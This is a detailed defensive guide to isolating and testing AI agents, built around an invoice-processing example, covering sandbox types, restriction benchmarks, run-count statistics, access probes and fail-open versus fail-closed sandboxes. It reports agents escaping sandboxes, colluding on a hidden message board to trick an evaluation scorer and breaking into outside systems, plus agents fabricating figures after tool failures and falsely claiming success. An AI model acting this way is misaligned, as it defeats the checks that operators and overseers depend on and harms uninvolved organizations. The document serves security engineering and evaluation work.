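Events in July 2026 also suggest that agents may probe for escapes even without an attacker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

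This happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which OpenAI asked the models to exploit software. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because OpenAI wanted to find out what they could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, investigated how the agents behaved from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

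Very difficult tasks seem to have contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up when they couldn't succeed legitimately.

The incident shows that some agents will look for a way out without an outsider telling them to, so Multikernel's claim is false as a general rule. But this doesn't mean an invoice agent is likely to attack its container, because the agent has a job it can normally finish and nobody has asked it to exploit anything. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they used the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions.

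OpenAI measured that reduction itself, on a test it created after the incident, and the result doesn't give a rate for office work. The METR and Redwood investigation didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An ordinary workload can also contain an impossible task, such as opening an invoice whose password is unknown. The agent should have a permitted way to report the locked invoice and stop.

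The incident is limited evidence for replacing containers with virtual machines. OpenAI describes the sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers". The agents got out through an internal package service that the sandboxes were allowed to reach. The service had previously unknown flaws and its own internet connection. A virtual machine's separate kernel doesn't protect a service that the agent is allowed to contact.

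Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, which discusses the incident, argues for virtual machines as the main boundary but says isolation alone is not enough. It also recommends blocking the network by default and keeping credentials outside that boundary, as the invoice agent's design already does. If the operator moved the agent to a microVM and then connected it to a package service, the agent could be easier to exploit than it was in the container.

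OpenAI had tested the sandbox and received warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent get forbidden internet access, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings. Since then, OpenAI has worked on more isolated sandboxes and on network controls that should hold even if an attacker compromises one supporting service.

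### Checking layers and the code they add

AWS released Strands Box to add checks on how an agent uses the access it still has. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes it as an open-source sandbox in developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon.

Strands Box runs the agent inside Seatbelt, the macOS process sandbox. It sends the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints, which block anything the rules don't allow. The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a company could let an agent publish code only after its tests pass, or block web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data.

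These rules don't cover reads from a folder that the operator grants directly in the settings file. Seatbelt controls access to that folder, and the checkpoints don't record what the agent reads there. A rule that blocks web requests after the agent reads customer data therefore wouldn't take effect if the data were in such a folder. For the rule to work, the operator must not grant the folder directly and must make the agent read it through the checkpoints.

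The main drawback is that there is more code to trust. Interpreters and programs that intercept network traffic are complicated, and they handle input that an attacker may have written. In AWS's post on the design, Brooker concedes that more code gives more opportunity for bugs, and that here "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily, but neither step rules out such bugs.

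Sandlock has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has about 7,000 lines of code and uses the supervisor only for decisions that the kernel can't make alone. A bug in the supervisor might therefore let the agent reach the wrong host while Landlock still protected the employee's files.

The *Strands Shell Security Model*, from AWS's Strands Agents, calls Strands Shell "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox" because it runs in the same process as the program that uses it. Strands Agents recommends combining it with a container for adversarial workloads. The container still limits what the agent can reach if Strands Shell's checking code has a bug.

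Where a check is placed matters as much as its size. AWS argues that effective controls have to be outside the agent, where manipulating the model can't bypass them. In 2026, OpenAI fixed flaws in Codex that arose because enforcement was placed inside something the agent controlled.

### Which type to use

For a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, a process sandbox is usually the most practical choice. The assistant needs the developer's real files and tools, and putting them all in a virtual machine would take longer to set up and hide little from it. When the developer wants to run an unfamiliar project, a microVM is better, because the code may come from an attacker and needs none of the developer's other files. Docker now offers microVMs for coding agents.

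A company that runs code for several customers on one server should also use microVMs, since a kernel bug could expose one customer's data to another. The 1990s accounting program from earlier needs a full virtual machine if it runs only on Windows. The virtual machine takes tens of seconds to start, which is acceptable for a monthly job.

The choice is harder for the invoice agent. A malicious PDF could exploit a bug in the text extractor to run an attacker's code in the container, and that code could then attack the host's kernel. The attack requires a bug in both the extractor and the kernel, and installing updates promptly will fix many such bugs. But if the host also stores payroll files, one successful attack would expose far more than a month's invoices.

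Moving the agent to a microVM would add less than a second to a monthly run, and the agent doesn't need a GPU. The microVM would also separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, as NVIDIA recommends. The operator would need a host that supports hardware virtualization and a new way to pass in the invoices and collect the table.

Firecracker can run the agent in a microVM without giving it a network connection. *Tracekit Box* explains that Firecracker's virtual socket lets the host offer only selected channels. The harness could use one to send commands and receive their output, while the submission tool stays outside the microVM. If the company already runs microVMs, the operator should use one. If it doesn't, running the existing container on a machine that holds nothing else of value may provide most of the benefit with less work.

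## Testing that the intended work still succeeds

Operators have to check that the agent can still do its job under whichever type of isolation they choose. Most benchmarks give little guidance, because they let agents do almost anything in their containers. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how restrictions affect agents' performance using Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security rules to an existing benchmark without changing its tasks.

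### What Boundary-Bench measured

The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks for the Linux command line, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Boundary-Bench can restrict network egress, the files an agent can write and its administrator privileges. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | Network | Files | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unrestricted | Writable | Root |
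| Non-root | Unrestricted | Whatever an ordinary user can write | An ordinary user who can't become root |
| NIST-derived high | 205 permitted domains, plus the agent's own model service | Read-only outside the workspace, temporary folders and the agent's own settings and caches | As above, with no capabilities and no way to gain rights |

The strictest condition is named after NIST, the US standards institute whose catalog of security controls inspired the rules. This condition doesn't restrict reading files. Linux enforces all the rules, and nobody tells the agent about them, so it discovers them only through ordinary errors such as a refused write.

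Before each run, a set of probes checked that forbidden operations failed and permitted ones worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers replaced the sandbox, so a faulty setup never counted against the agent. The grading program ran outside the sandbox, where the rules couldn't interfere with it.

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models, each in a fixed harness, three times on every task in every condition, for a total of 9,612 runs. The cost columns compare each model's average cost per task with its average in the open condition.

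| Model | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, non-root | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +11% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +20% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +7% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +19% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +19% | +33% |
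| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 0% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | −1% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +30% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +21% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +50% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +81% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +77% | +167% |

Under the strictest rules, every model succeeded less often and cost more. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost more than doubled. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by only a fifth. An operator who checks only success rates would miss these cost increases.

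Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from about 74% to 61% when the agents lost root, and then to 59% when the researchers added the other limits. Losing root explains most of that drop, but the network limit might have looked more harmful if it had come first, because a task that needs root to install a package usually needs the network to download it too.

### Why some tasks lost much more than others

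Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strictest rules. Two of them, for example, require the agent to install a program in a folder that the rules make read-only. The researchers confirmed that each of the other 82 has a permitted solution. The benchmark's own reference solution still worked for 50 of these, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the other 32.

On the 50 tasks, the average success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that Davidovich and colleagues call indistinguishable from noise. On the 32 tasks, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

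This is encouraging for least-privilege design. Boundary-Bench applied the same rules to every task and deliberately added no domains for particular tasks. An operator who first works out what the job needs should get results closer to those for the 50 tasks, where restrictions barely reduced success. The 32 tasks better show what happens when the operator has removed something the usual method relies on.

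An operator can predict whether the task will still work by writing an ordinary script that does the job in the usual way and running it in the restricted container without a model. If the script can't extract the text of last month's invoices and write a table, there is no point in paying for agent runs until somebody has fixed the container.

Boundary-Bench covers only command-line work, so it provides no evidence about removing a desktop or an accessibility interface. Its three runs per task are also too few to rank models that scored within a few points of each other. The newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrates the time, memory and processor limits, which reduces timeouts and measurement noise.

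### When the check is wrong

The check that decides whether a task succeeded can depend on access that the operator removed. In one task, the agent had to build the database program SQLite. Under the strictest rules, all 36 runs failed because the check looked only in system locations that the agent couldn't write to. When the researchers changed the check to accept a copy in the workspace, 80.6% of the runs passed, against 97.2% in the open condition, so the original check had caused most of the failures.

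A check can also pass when the agent hasn't done the intended work. Another task asked for the number of tokens in an online dataset that the strictest rules blocked. The check tested only whether a file contained the correct number, 79,586. In 13 runs the agent submitted that number, although it couldn't have computed it from the dataset. The model may have memorized the answer.

The invoice operator could make the same mistake by testing with old invoices whose totals are also in last year's tables or in the agent's stored notes. Changing a few amounts in the test copies would prevent this. The check should compare every row with totals a person has verified, and confirm that a test version of the internal service received the rows.

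### The comparison step by step

1. Fix the tasks and the check. The invoice operator could use copies of past folders, and add a scan, a password-protected file, a credit note and an invoice in a foreign currency so that rare cases are certain to appear.
2. Decide on the largest acceptable drop in success, the number of runs and the reasons for discarding a run, before seeing any results. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), for example, fixed a margin of 5 points before its main runs.
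3. Measure the unrestricted baseline with the model, harness and prompts that the operator will deploy. Since the agent still has all its access at this stage, the test machine should contain no real secrets.
4. Remove one item at a time, and do a few runs after each removal. Put the item back before removing the next.
5. Remove everything together and run the full comparison against the baseline.
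6. Mix the two conditions, for example by choosing at random which one to run next.
7. Record the success, time, cost and refusals of every run.
8. Find the cause of each failure. After any change to the restrictions, repeat the full comparison with new runs.

Removing items one at a time makes it much easier to find the cause of a failure, but it can miss failures that occur only when several items are removed together. For example, an agent that can inspect an invoice's layout in either a browser or an image viewer will still work if it loses one of them, but may fail if it loses both.

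If all the baseline tests run on Monday and all the restricted ones on Friday, a difference in results might come from something else that changed during the week, such as a model update or a busier server. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure settings alone can move coding scores by several percentage points. Both sets of tests therefore need the same memory and time limits, unless the operator is testing those limits.

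The model and harness must also stay the same. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success rate in the open condition fell from 71.9% to 34.5%, a far larger change than any restriction caused.

### How many runs are enough

An agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it choose the same words every time. A 3-point drop in a single comparison after removing the browser is therefore very weak evidence that the browser mattered.

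It is also a mistake to conclude that a restriction is harmless because a small test found no significant difference, since small tests rarely find one. The operator needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives the number of runs needed in each condition, which in decimals is

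n = f × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂ − d)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the restrictions, and d is the largest drop the operator would accept. The factor f depends on how often the test may give the wrong answer. A one-sided 5% level means a 5% chance of approving restrictions that cause a drop of d. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of approving restrictions that cause no drop. These two values give f ≈ 6.183.

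If the agent succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions and the operator wants to rule out a drop of 5 points, then

n = 6.183 × (0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 445.2

This rounds up to 446 runs per condition. Ruling out a 10-point drop takes 112, because doubling the margin divides the required number of runs by four.

Detecting a complete breakage takes far fewer runs. If the agent normally succeeds on a folder 90% of the time, the chance of three failures in a row is only 1 in 1,000. A few runs are therefore enough to catch severe damage when the operator removes one item at a time. The number of runs needed to detect subtler differences varies a lot. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, for one coding task, detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart took 39 to 113.

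### Pairing, repeats and perfect records

The operator can often save runs by testing each folder in both conditions and comparing the results folder by folder. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance formula for this design. If both conditions have the same success rate, it reduces the sum to

number of pairs = 6.183 × s ÷ d²

where s is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. If the two results are unrelated, s is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and the operator still needs 446 pairs. If the same difficult folders tend to fail in both conditions, s might be 9%, and 223 pairs are enough.

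Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of about 2.15 on public leaderboards, where models tend to fail the same questions. For the invoice agent, pairing will reduce the number less if failures are random than if they come from particular folders.

These calculations assume independent runs. A monthly job produces only 12 folders a year, so the operator might run 24 old folders 19 times each to get 456 runs. The operator would then know very precisely how the agent handles those 24 folders, but much less about how it will handle the next one. *Stateful CARS* (2026) had this problem with six sets of runs on the same 15 tasks. Four of the six failed a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin only because the results were too uncertain, and the paper estimates that a proper test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

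An agent that completes 60 test runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 5%, since an agent with a 5% failure rate would complete all 60 runs 4.6% of the time. An operator who requires 99 successes in 100 would need 299 runs without a failure to support that rate with 95% confidence.

Averages can also hide failures in rare cases, and ordinary runs, like recordings, may miss those cases altogether. Suppose one folder in 50 contains a password-protected file, and a restriction makes the agent fail on every such folder. Overall success falls by only 2 percentage points, so the restriction would probably pass a test that allows a 5-point drop. The operator should test rare cases separately and require each to pass.

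Much of the invoice job can be tested without statistics. The text extractor doesn't use a model, so it should produce the same output every time. The operator can run it on several years of invoices in both the old and new images and check that the output files are identical. This takes minutes and would reveal a missing font or library more reliably than hundreds of agent runs.

### Sorting the failures

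The operator then has to decide why each failed run failed, because the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | Signs | How to confirm it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access | A refusal or a missing program comes just before the work goes wrong, and the same folder fails repeatedly | Restore only that item and run the folder again | Restore the item, or provide a narrower substitute |
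| Broken environment | The output folder has the wrong owner, the disk is full or the test service is down | Run the fixed script without the model | Repair the fault and repeat the run |
| Ordinary model variation | The folder sometimes passes and sometimes fails in both conditions | Run it several more times in each | Count the failure and leave the restrictions alone |

Blocked actions are useful clues to why a run failed, but they don't prove the cause. On the 32 Boundary-Bench tasks that needed a new solution, failed runs averaged 5.9 blocked actions and successful runs averaged 2.2. On the tasks whose reference solution still worked, successful runs had slightly more blocked actions than failed ones, apparently because agents hit a restriction, tried something else and finished the job. An agent may also notice that the browser is missing and choose a worse method without triggering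 a blocked action.

Boundary-Bench repeated an attempt only if the setup, the harness, the model service or the grading program had malfunctioned, and never repeated a run after scoring it. This rule makes it harder to blame the environment for an inconvenient failure and run the test again. Boundary-Bench also kept runs that the model provider's safety filters had ended, because a company using the same service would encounter those filters too.

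### Removing the desktop and the accessibility bus

The invoice job shouldn't need the desktop, browser, input tools or accessibility bus in the ready-made image, but some programs look for a display or an accessibility bus when they start. On Linux, the operator can typically expect the following:

| Program | What it looks for at start-up | What happens if that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `pdftotext` and Tesseract, which extract and recognize text | Neither | Nothing changes |
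| A PDF viewer built with GTK, a common toolkit for drawing windows | A display and the accessibility bus | Without the bus, it prints a warning and works; without a display, it exits |
| Chromium | A display, unless it runs in headless mode, and a message bus | In headless mode, it may print bus errors and still work |
| LibreOffice | A display, unless it runs in headless mode | In headless mode, it still converts documents |
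| OpenCV, a library that can clean up scans | In its usual Python version, a graphics library that often arrives with the desktop | The script stops on loading OpenCV; the headless version avoids this |
| PyAutoGUI, a library for simulated input | A display, as soon as a script loads it | The script stops, even if it would never have clicked anything |

The operator should start with the accessibility bus alone and leave the display running. Suppose a GTK program then prints "Couldn't connect to accessibility bus". Four checks help to determine whether this warning is harmless:

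- Did the program finish, and report success to the system?
- Is its output the same as in the baseline for the same invoice?
- Did it take the same time? A program may wait about 25 seconds for a reply from a message bus before it gives up.
- If there is a difference, does it disappear when the operator restores the bus and return when they remove it again?

If a program prints the warning but produces an identical file just as quickly, it has lost nothing the job needs. If it pauses for 25 seconds on each of 50 invoices, the result is still correct but the job takes over 20 minutes longer. Setting `NO_AT_BRIDGE=1` stops GTK 3 programs from looking for the bus, which usually removes both the warning and the delay.

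Hiding harmless warnings also helps because the model reads them. An agent that sees a warning about the accessibility bus may spend several steps trying to repair the bus, even though the task doesn't need it.

Next, the operator restores the bus and removes the input tools, then the browser, and then the desktop with its display. The last removal is the most likely to cause trouble, because it may also remove packages that look unrelated, such as fonts. If a PDF doesn't include its own fonts, the program that turns its pages into images uses whatever fonts are installed. With a poor substitute, Tesseract might read an 8 as a 3 without printing a warning.

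Rebuilding the image from a short package list, as the launch configuration does, can cause similar losses. The build command skips recommended packages, which may include the data that `pdftotext` needs for some Chinese, Japanese and Korean invoices. The operator would catch this by comparing the text extracted from old invoices before removing everything together and starting the full comparison.

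### Wrong totals that look right

A missing program doesn't always cause an error. If no OCR program is available and the agent runs `pdftotext` on a scan, the tool normally finds no text, writes an almost empty file and exits with a success code. The agent then has to notice that the text is missing.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents respond to faults like this. Four agents attempted 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, with particular tool calls deliberately made to fail. In 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly 46% of the time, honestly reported a failure 37% of the time and stated something false or unsupported in the other 17%.

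Agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data and no error, but in only 15% when the operating system denied permission. Of the runs where permission was denied, 78% ended in an honest failure. In one run, an agent that had received half of the rows reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, so repeating failed calls wasn't the main source of the false answers.

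Empty results mislead agents less often than partial ones. In a separate test, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulty tool returned, and about 20% of the runs with an empty result ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 35% of the runs with partial data. However, agents seldom recover from an empty result. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 runs ended with a search that returned nothing. Agents retried with different words in 11 of them and never found the missing data. Most answers expressed some doubt, but 12% contained an invented figure.

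The best remedy is to make the failure obvious. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that an agent reports a failure honestly when the tool returns a clear error. The invoice agent's extraction tool should therefore return an error such as "no text found, possibly a scan" instead of an empty file. Instructions help less when there is no error to notice. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, telling agents never to invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17% to 14%, but did not help when the tool returned partial data.

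Automatic checks can miss these errors too. Kaynar and colleagues had a program recalculate totals from the data the agent had received, but if the agent received only half the rows, the two totals would still match. For the invoice agent, a row count will catch a missing invoice but not an invented amount. In tests, the operator can compare every amount with a verified table. In live use, the operator can compare amounts with purchase orders, which are an independent source.

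### Costly detours

An agent may also get the right answer at a much higher cost. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times in each condition on a task that involved compiling the program CompCert. Its success rate stayed at about 84% under the strictest rules, but the median cost rose by a factor of 2.9. After reading all the restricted runs on this task and one other, they attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding missing tools from source code.

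Across the 82 solvable tasks, successful runs under the strictest rules used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same model on the same task in the open condition. Agents rarely gave up early. About 59% of the additional failures ran out of time, and 37% finished with a wrong solution.

If the invoice agent can't open a PDF with the usual program, it might write its own PDF reader in Python, which could work on this month's invoices but fail on next month's. The operator should compare the cost and time of successful runs with the baseline, and read the records of any unusually long runs. Raising the time limit would let more of these workarounds finish, but restoring one small program is usually cheaper.

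### False reports of success

An agent can also report success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Agents wrongly claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The comparison involves only three kinds of task, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

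*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar programming example where one model submitted work in every run but solved the problem in only 44% of them.

Checking the result of a run is more reliable than having another model judge success from the run's record. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. Their best score for distinguishing false successes from real ones was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success.

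A simple program can check whether the agent used the necessary tools, for instance whether Tesseract ran on every scan. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), such checks caught every failure that the researchers created by withholding the tools the checks looked for, but missed runs in which the agent used the right tools on the wrong document. The invoice operator can use a tool check to find suspicious runs, but should accept a run only after reading the stored totals back from the service.

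### Log-only modes and staged rollout

Some Linux controls can log actions they would normally block while still allowing them. AppArmor does this in complain mode and SELinux in permissive mode, and seccomp can log a system call and still allow it. A network proxy can do the same for requests to sites outside its allowlist.

These modes are useful after the operator has drafted the rules and before enforcing them. A month in log-only mode might show that the text extractor looks for a settings file in a home folder. Because nothing is refused, the log can't show whether the agent would handle a refusal easily or fail at a later step that isn't in the log. Deleting a program from the image also has no log-only equivalent. Because the agent keeps all its access, a malicious invoice could still get the agent to misuse it, so testing with copies of old invoices on a test machine is safer than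 using live ones.

After the full comparison, the operator can roll out the restricted agent in stages. In October, the agent could process copies of the real invoices and send its totals to the test service while the old process submits the official ones. If the two tables agree, the restricted agent can take over in November, with the clerk checking every total for at least three months to include suppliers who bill quarterly. For a busier job, the operator could send one run in 20 to the restricted agent and gradually increase the share.

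The operator should keep the old image in case the new one fails, but a person should decide whether to switch back to it. If the harness switches back automatically, it fails open, meaning it keeps running without the protection. An attacker could then send an invoice that crashes the restricted agent, and the harness would pass the same invoice to the old agent, which has a browser and an internet connection.

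## Testing that removed access is really gone

The operator has to test each removal separately by trying to use the access and checking that the attempt fails. Successful runs don't show that the access is gone. The invoice job, for example, never uses the camera, so it succeeds whether or not the agent can open the camera.

### Pairing a forbidden action with an allowed one

A failed attempt can also be misleading. Suppose the operator runs the download tool `curl` in the invoice agent's container to check that the container can't reach the internet. If the image doesn't include `curl`, the command will fail even if the network is open.

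Each test of removed access needs to be paired with an allowed action that must succeed under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes an open-source tool of the same name that runs coding agents under a separate user account. The tool's demo creates a throwaway project, turns off the network and runs one command that writes a file to the project and tries to read a private key in the user's home folder. The write succeeds and the read fails. If both failed, the test itself would probably be broken.

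The allowed action shows that the test ran, but not that it could have detected the access. A camera probe will fail on any server without a camera. The operator should also run each probe somewhere that has the access, such as an ordinary desktop session, and confirm that it succeeds there.

Inside the sandbox, the probe must run as the same user and in the same way as the agent's own commands. The invoice agent's harness can send a script of probes through `docker exec`, just as it does with the model's commands:

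```bash
docker exec -i invoices-2026-10 python3 - < probes.py
```

If the operator adds `--user root`, or starts a second container with slightly different options, the test results apply to a process the agent never uses.

Probes should be harmless, because some of them may succeed. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a 2026 proposal for grading sandboxes, comes with a test program called ast-probe. To check whether it can write to a protected file, ast-probe opens the file and closes it without writing anything. It records the names and lengths of environment variables, but not their values.

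### Probes for the invoice agent

| Removed access | Attempt that must fail | Allowed action that must succeed | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Connect to the X11 sockets, including the abstract one, and to the Wayland socket | Turn a PDF page into an image | The display may demand a key after the program connects, but connecting at all means the agent can reach it |
| Input devices | Open `/dev/uinput` for writing and the devices in `/dev/input` for reading, then close them | Open `/dev/null` | The host may have no such devices |
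| Accessibility bus | Connect to the session bus at `/run/user/1000/bus` and to any socket in `/run/user/1000/at-spi` | Create a socket in `/tmp` and connect to it | The variable that holds the bus's address may be missing even though the socket is there |
| Clipboard | Read a marker word that somebody has just copied on the host | Read a marker word from a file in `/in` | The image may simply lack a clipboard program |
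| Network | Connect directly to the operator's own test server, by name and by number, and to the internal service | Submit a table to the test service through the submission tool | A program that obeys a proxy setting may fail where a direct connection would work |
| Credentials | Find a fake password, which the operator has given to the harness, in the container's files or environment variables | Submit a table through the tool, which uses that password | `HOME` points to `/tmp`, so a search of the home folder finds nothing |
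| Host files | Read a marker file in the payroll folder, write to `/in` and connect to Docker's control socket | Read an invoice in `/in` and write to `/out` | The marker file's own permissions may block the read, so everyone on the host should be able to read it |

On Linux, programs normally read the desktop's clipboard through the display connection, so the display probe is the better test of both clipboard and display access. If staff view the agent's virtual desktop remotely, the operator should also try the marker word there, because many remote-viewing programs copy the clipboard between the two machines.

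The test needs the fake password because an empty container would pass a search for passwords even if the harness normally leaked them. When ast-probe finds no credentials, it sensibly reports that it can't assess credential protection. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists likely places for a leak, including `~/.netrc`, `~/.aws/credentials` and any environment variables the agent inherits.

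For the network probe, the operator can check the test server's log as well as the error message. If the log shows a connection from the probe, the network is open even if the probe reported an error.

A fixed list covers only the routes somebody thought of. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* explores the sandbox from inside and reports everything it can reach, including Unix sockets anywhere in the file system, so it could find a socket that isn't on the operator's list. Its fast mode skips some large folders and can miss sockets there.

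ControlPlane suggests testing a coding agent's built-in sandbox by asking the agent to run the tool, but acknowledges that the tool cannot stop the agent from rewriting the report. The invoice operator avoids this problem because the harness runs the probes and the model never handles the output.

Even a complete set of correct results shows only that the ordinary routes are closed, because these probes don't look for kernel bugs.

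### How GitLab's sandbox can fail open

When a sandbox can't start, it can fail open and let the work continue without the sandbox, or fail closed and stop the work. GitLab runs coding agents in a sandbox that fails open by default.

GitLab calls an agent's job a flow. A flow can run on a runner, a machine that carries out a project's automated jobs. A program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) is supposed to wrap the flow. It allows writes only in the working folder and `/tmp`, blocks access to SSH keys, and checks every network request against a list of permitted domains.

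According to GitLab, the sandbox applies only if the image includes SRT, the session runs on a runner, and the job has permission to create user and mount namespaces. If the job lacks that permission, the flow still runs, but without any of SRT's rules, and the agent can contact any server the runner can reach.

The log then contains a warning that ends "(insufficient privileges), running command directly", but the agent can still fix the bug or write the report it was asked for. GitLab writes, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." Someone who checks only the finished work has no reason to open the log.

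GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that this fallback keeps flows running while alerting users to the problem. That is convenient for a company trying out agents, but the alert is of little use if nobody reads it.

A company could lose the sandbox while trying to improve security. GitLab's hardened image runs as an ordinary user instead of root. With this image, SRT works only if the runner's host lets unprivileged users create namespaces, according to the Japanese edition of GitLab's guide. Some administrators forbid this as a precaution, which leaves the flow without a sandbox.

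GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes a job fail if it can't use the sandbox. Individual projects can't turn the setting off. But it only checks for a command named `srt`, and a project with its own image or setup script can give that name to any program. GitLab says it therefore can't guarantee isolation for those projects. It also recommends limiting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

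GitLab advises users to test their rules with a flow that prints the results. The probe has to be in the flow itself, not in the project's setup script, which runs before SRT takes effect. GitLab's security guidance also warns that the script's environment contains access tokens belonging to the user who started the flow, so a probe there would find open access even if the sandbox worked.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes rules that allow a tool, deny it or require approval. If a persistent error prevents the system from working out the rules, it fails closed and the agent receives no tools. However, the agent may always use a tool that has no rule, so a dangerous tool stays available if an administrator forgets to write a rule for it.

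### How Copilot's local sandbox fails closed

GitHub's Copilot app has a local sandbox, still in public preview, that limits an agent's access to files, the network and credentials. The Italian technology site ilsoftware.it reports that if the computer can't enforce the chosen policy, the sandboxed command fails instead of running without protection. The failure can alert the user to a problem.

Users can still leave the sandbox deliberately. The command `/sandbox off` disables it for a session, and Copilot may offer to run a blocked operation outside it. A company's administrator can remove that offer, which is a good idea for unattended work and for users who would accept the offer out of habit.

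In the Linux version, the local network restriction covers the app's own operations, but it can't separately control whether shell commands and local tool servers reach that network. A probe that used the app's own functions would fail as expected, while a shell command could still reach a printer or file server, so the operator has to test both.

Failing closed can let a fault stop useful work. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default configuration prevented agents from starting in new and uncustomized projects if sandboxing was on, according to GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026). A company that depends on agents all day might reasonably keep some low-risk jobs running during such a fault. The invoice job runs once a month and can wait for a repair, so it should fail closed.

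Docker doesn't guarantee this by itself. On a host without AppArmor or SELinux, for example, it starts the container without a security profile. The harness can run the probes as soon as the container starts and, if any result is wrong, stop before the model reads the first invoice.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

A sandbox can lack isolation even if nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its models had to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

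The models gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations. Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and found all three within a day. The earliest was from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

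Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and traced the three incidents to six of them. The six include only runs in which a model gained unauthorized access to real systems. Other runs may have had the same open connection without anything going wrong, so the count can't be used to estimate how often the isolation was missing.

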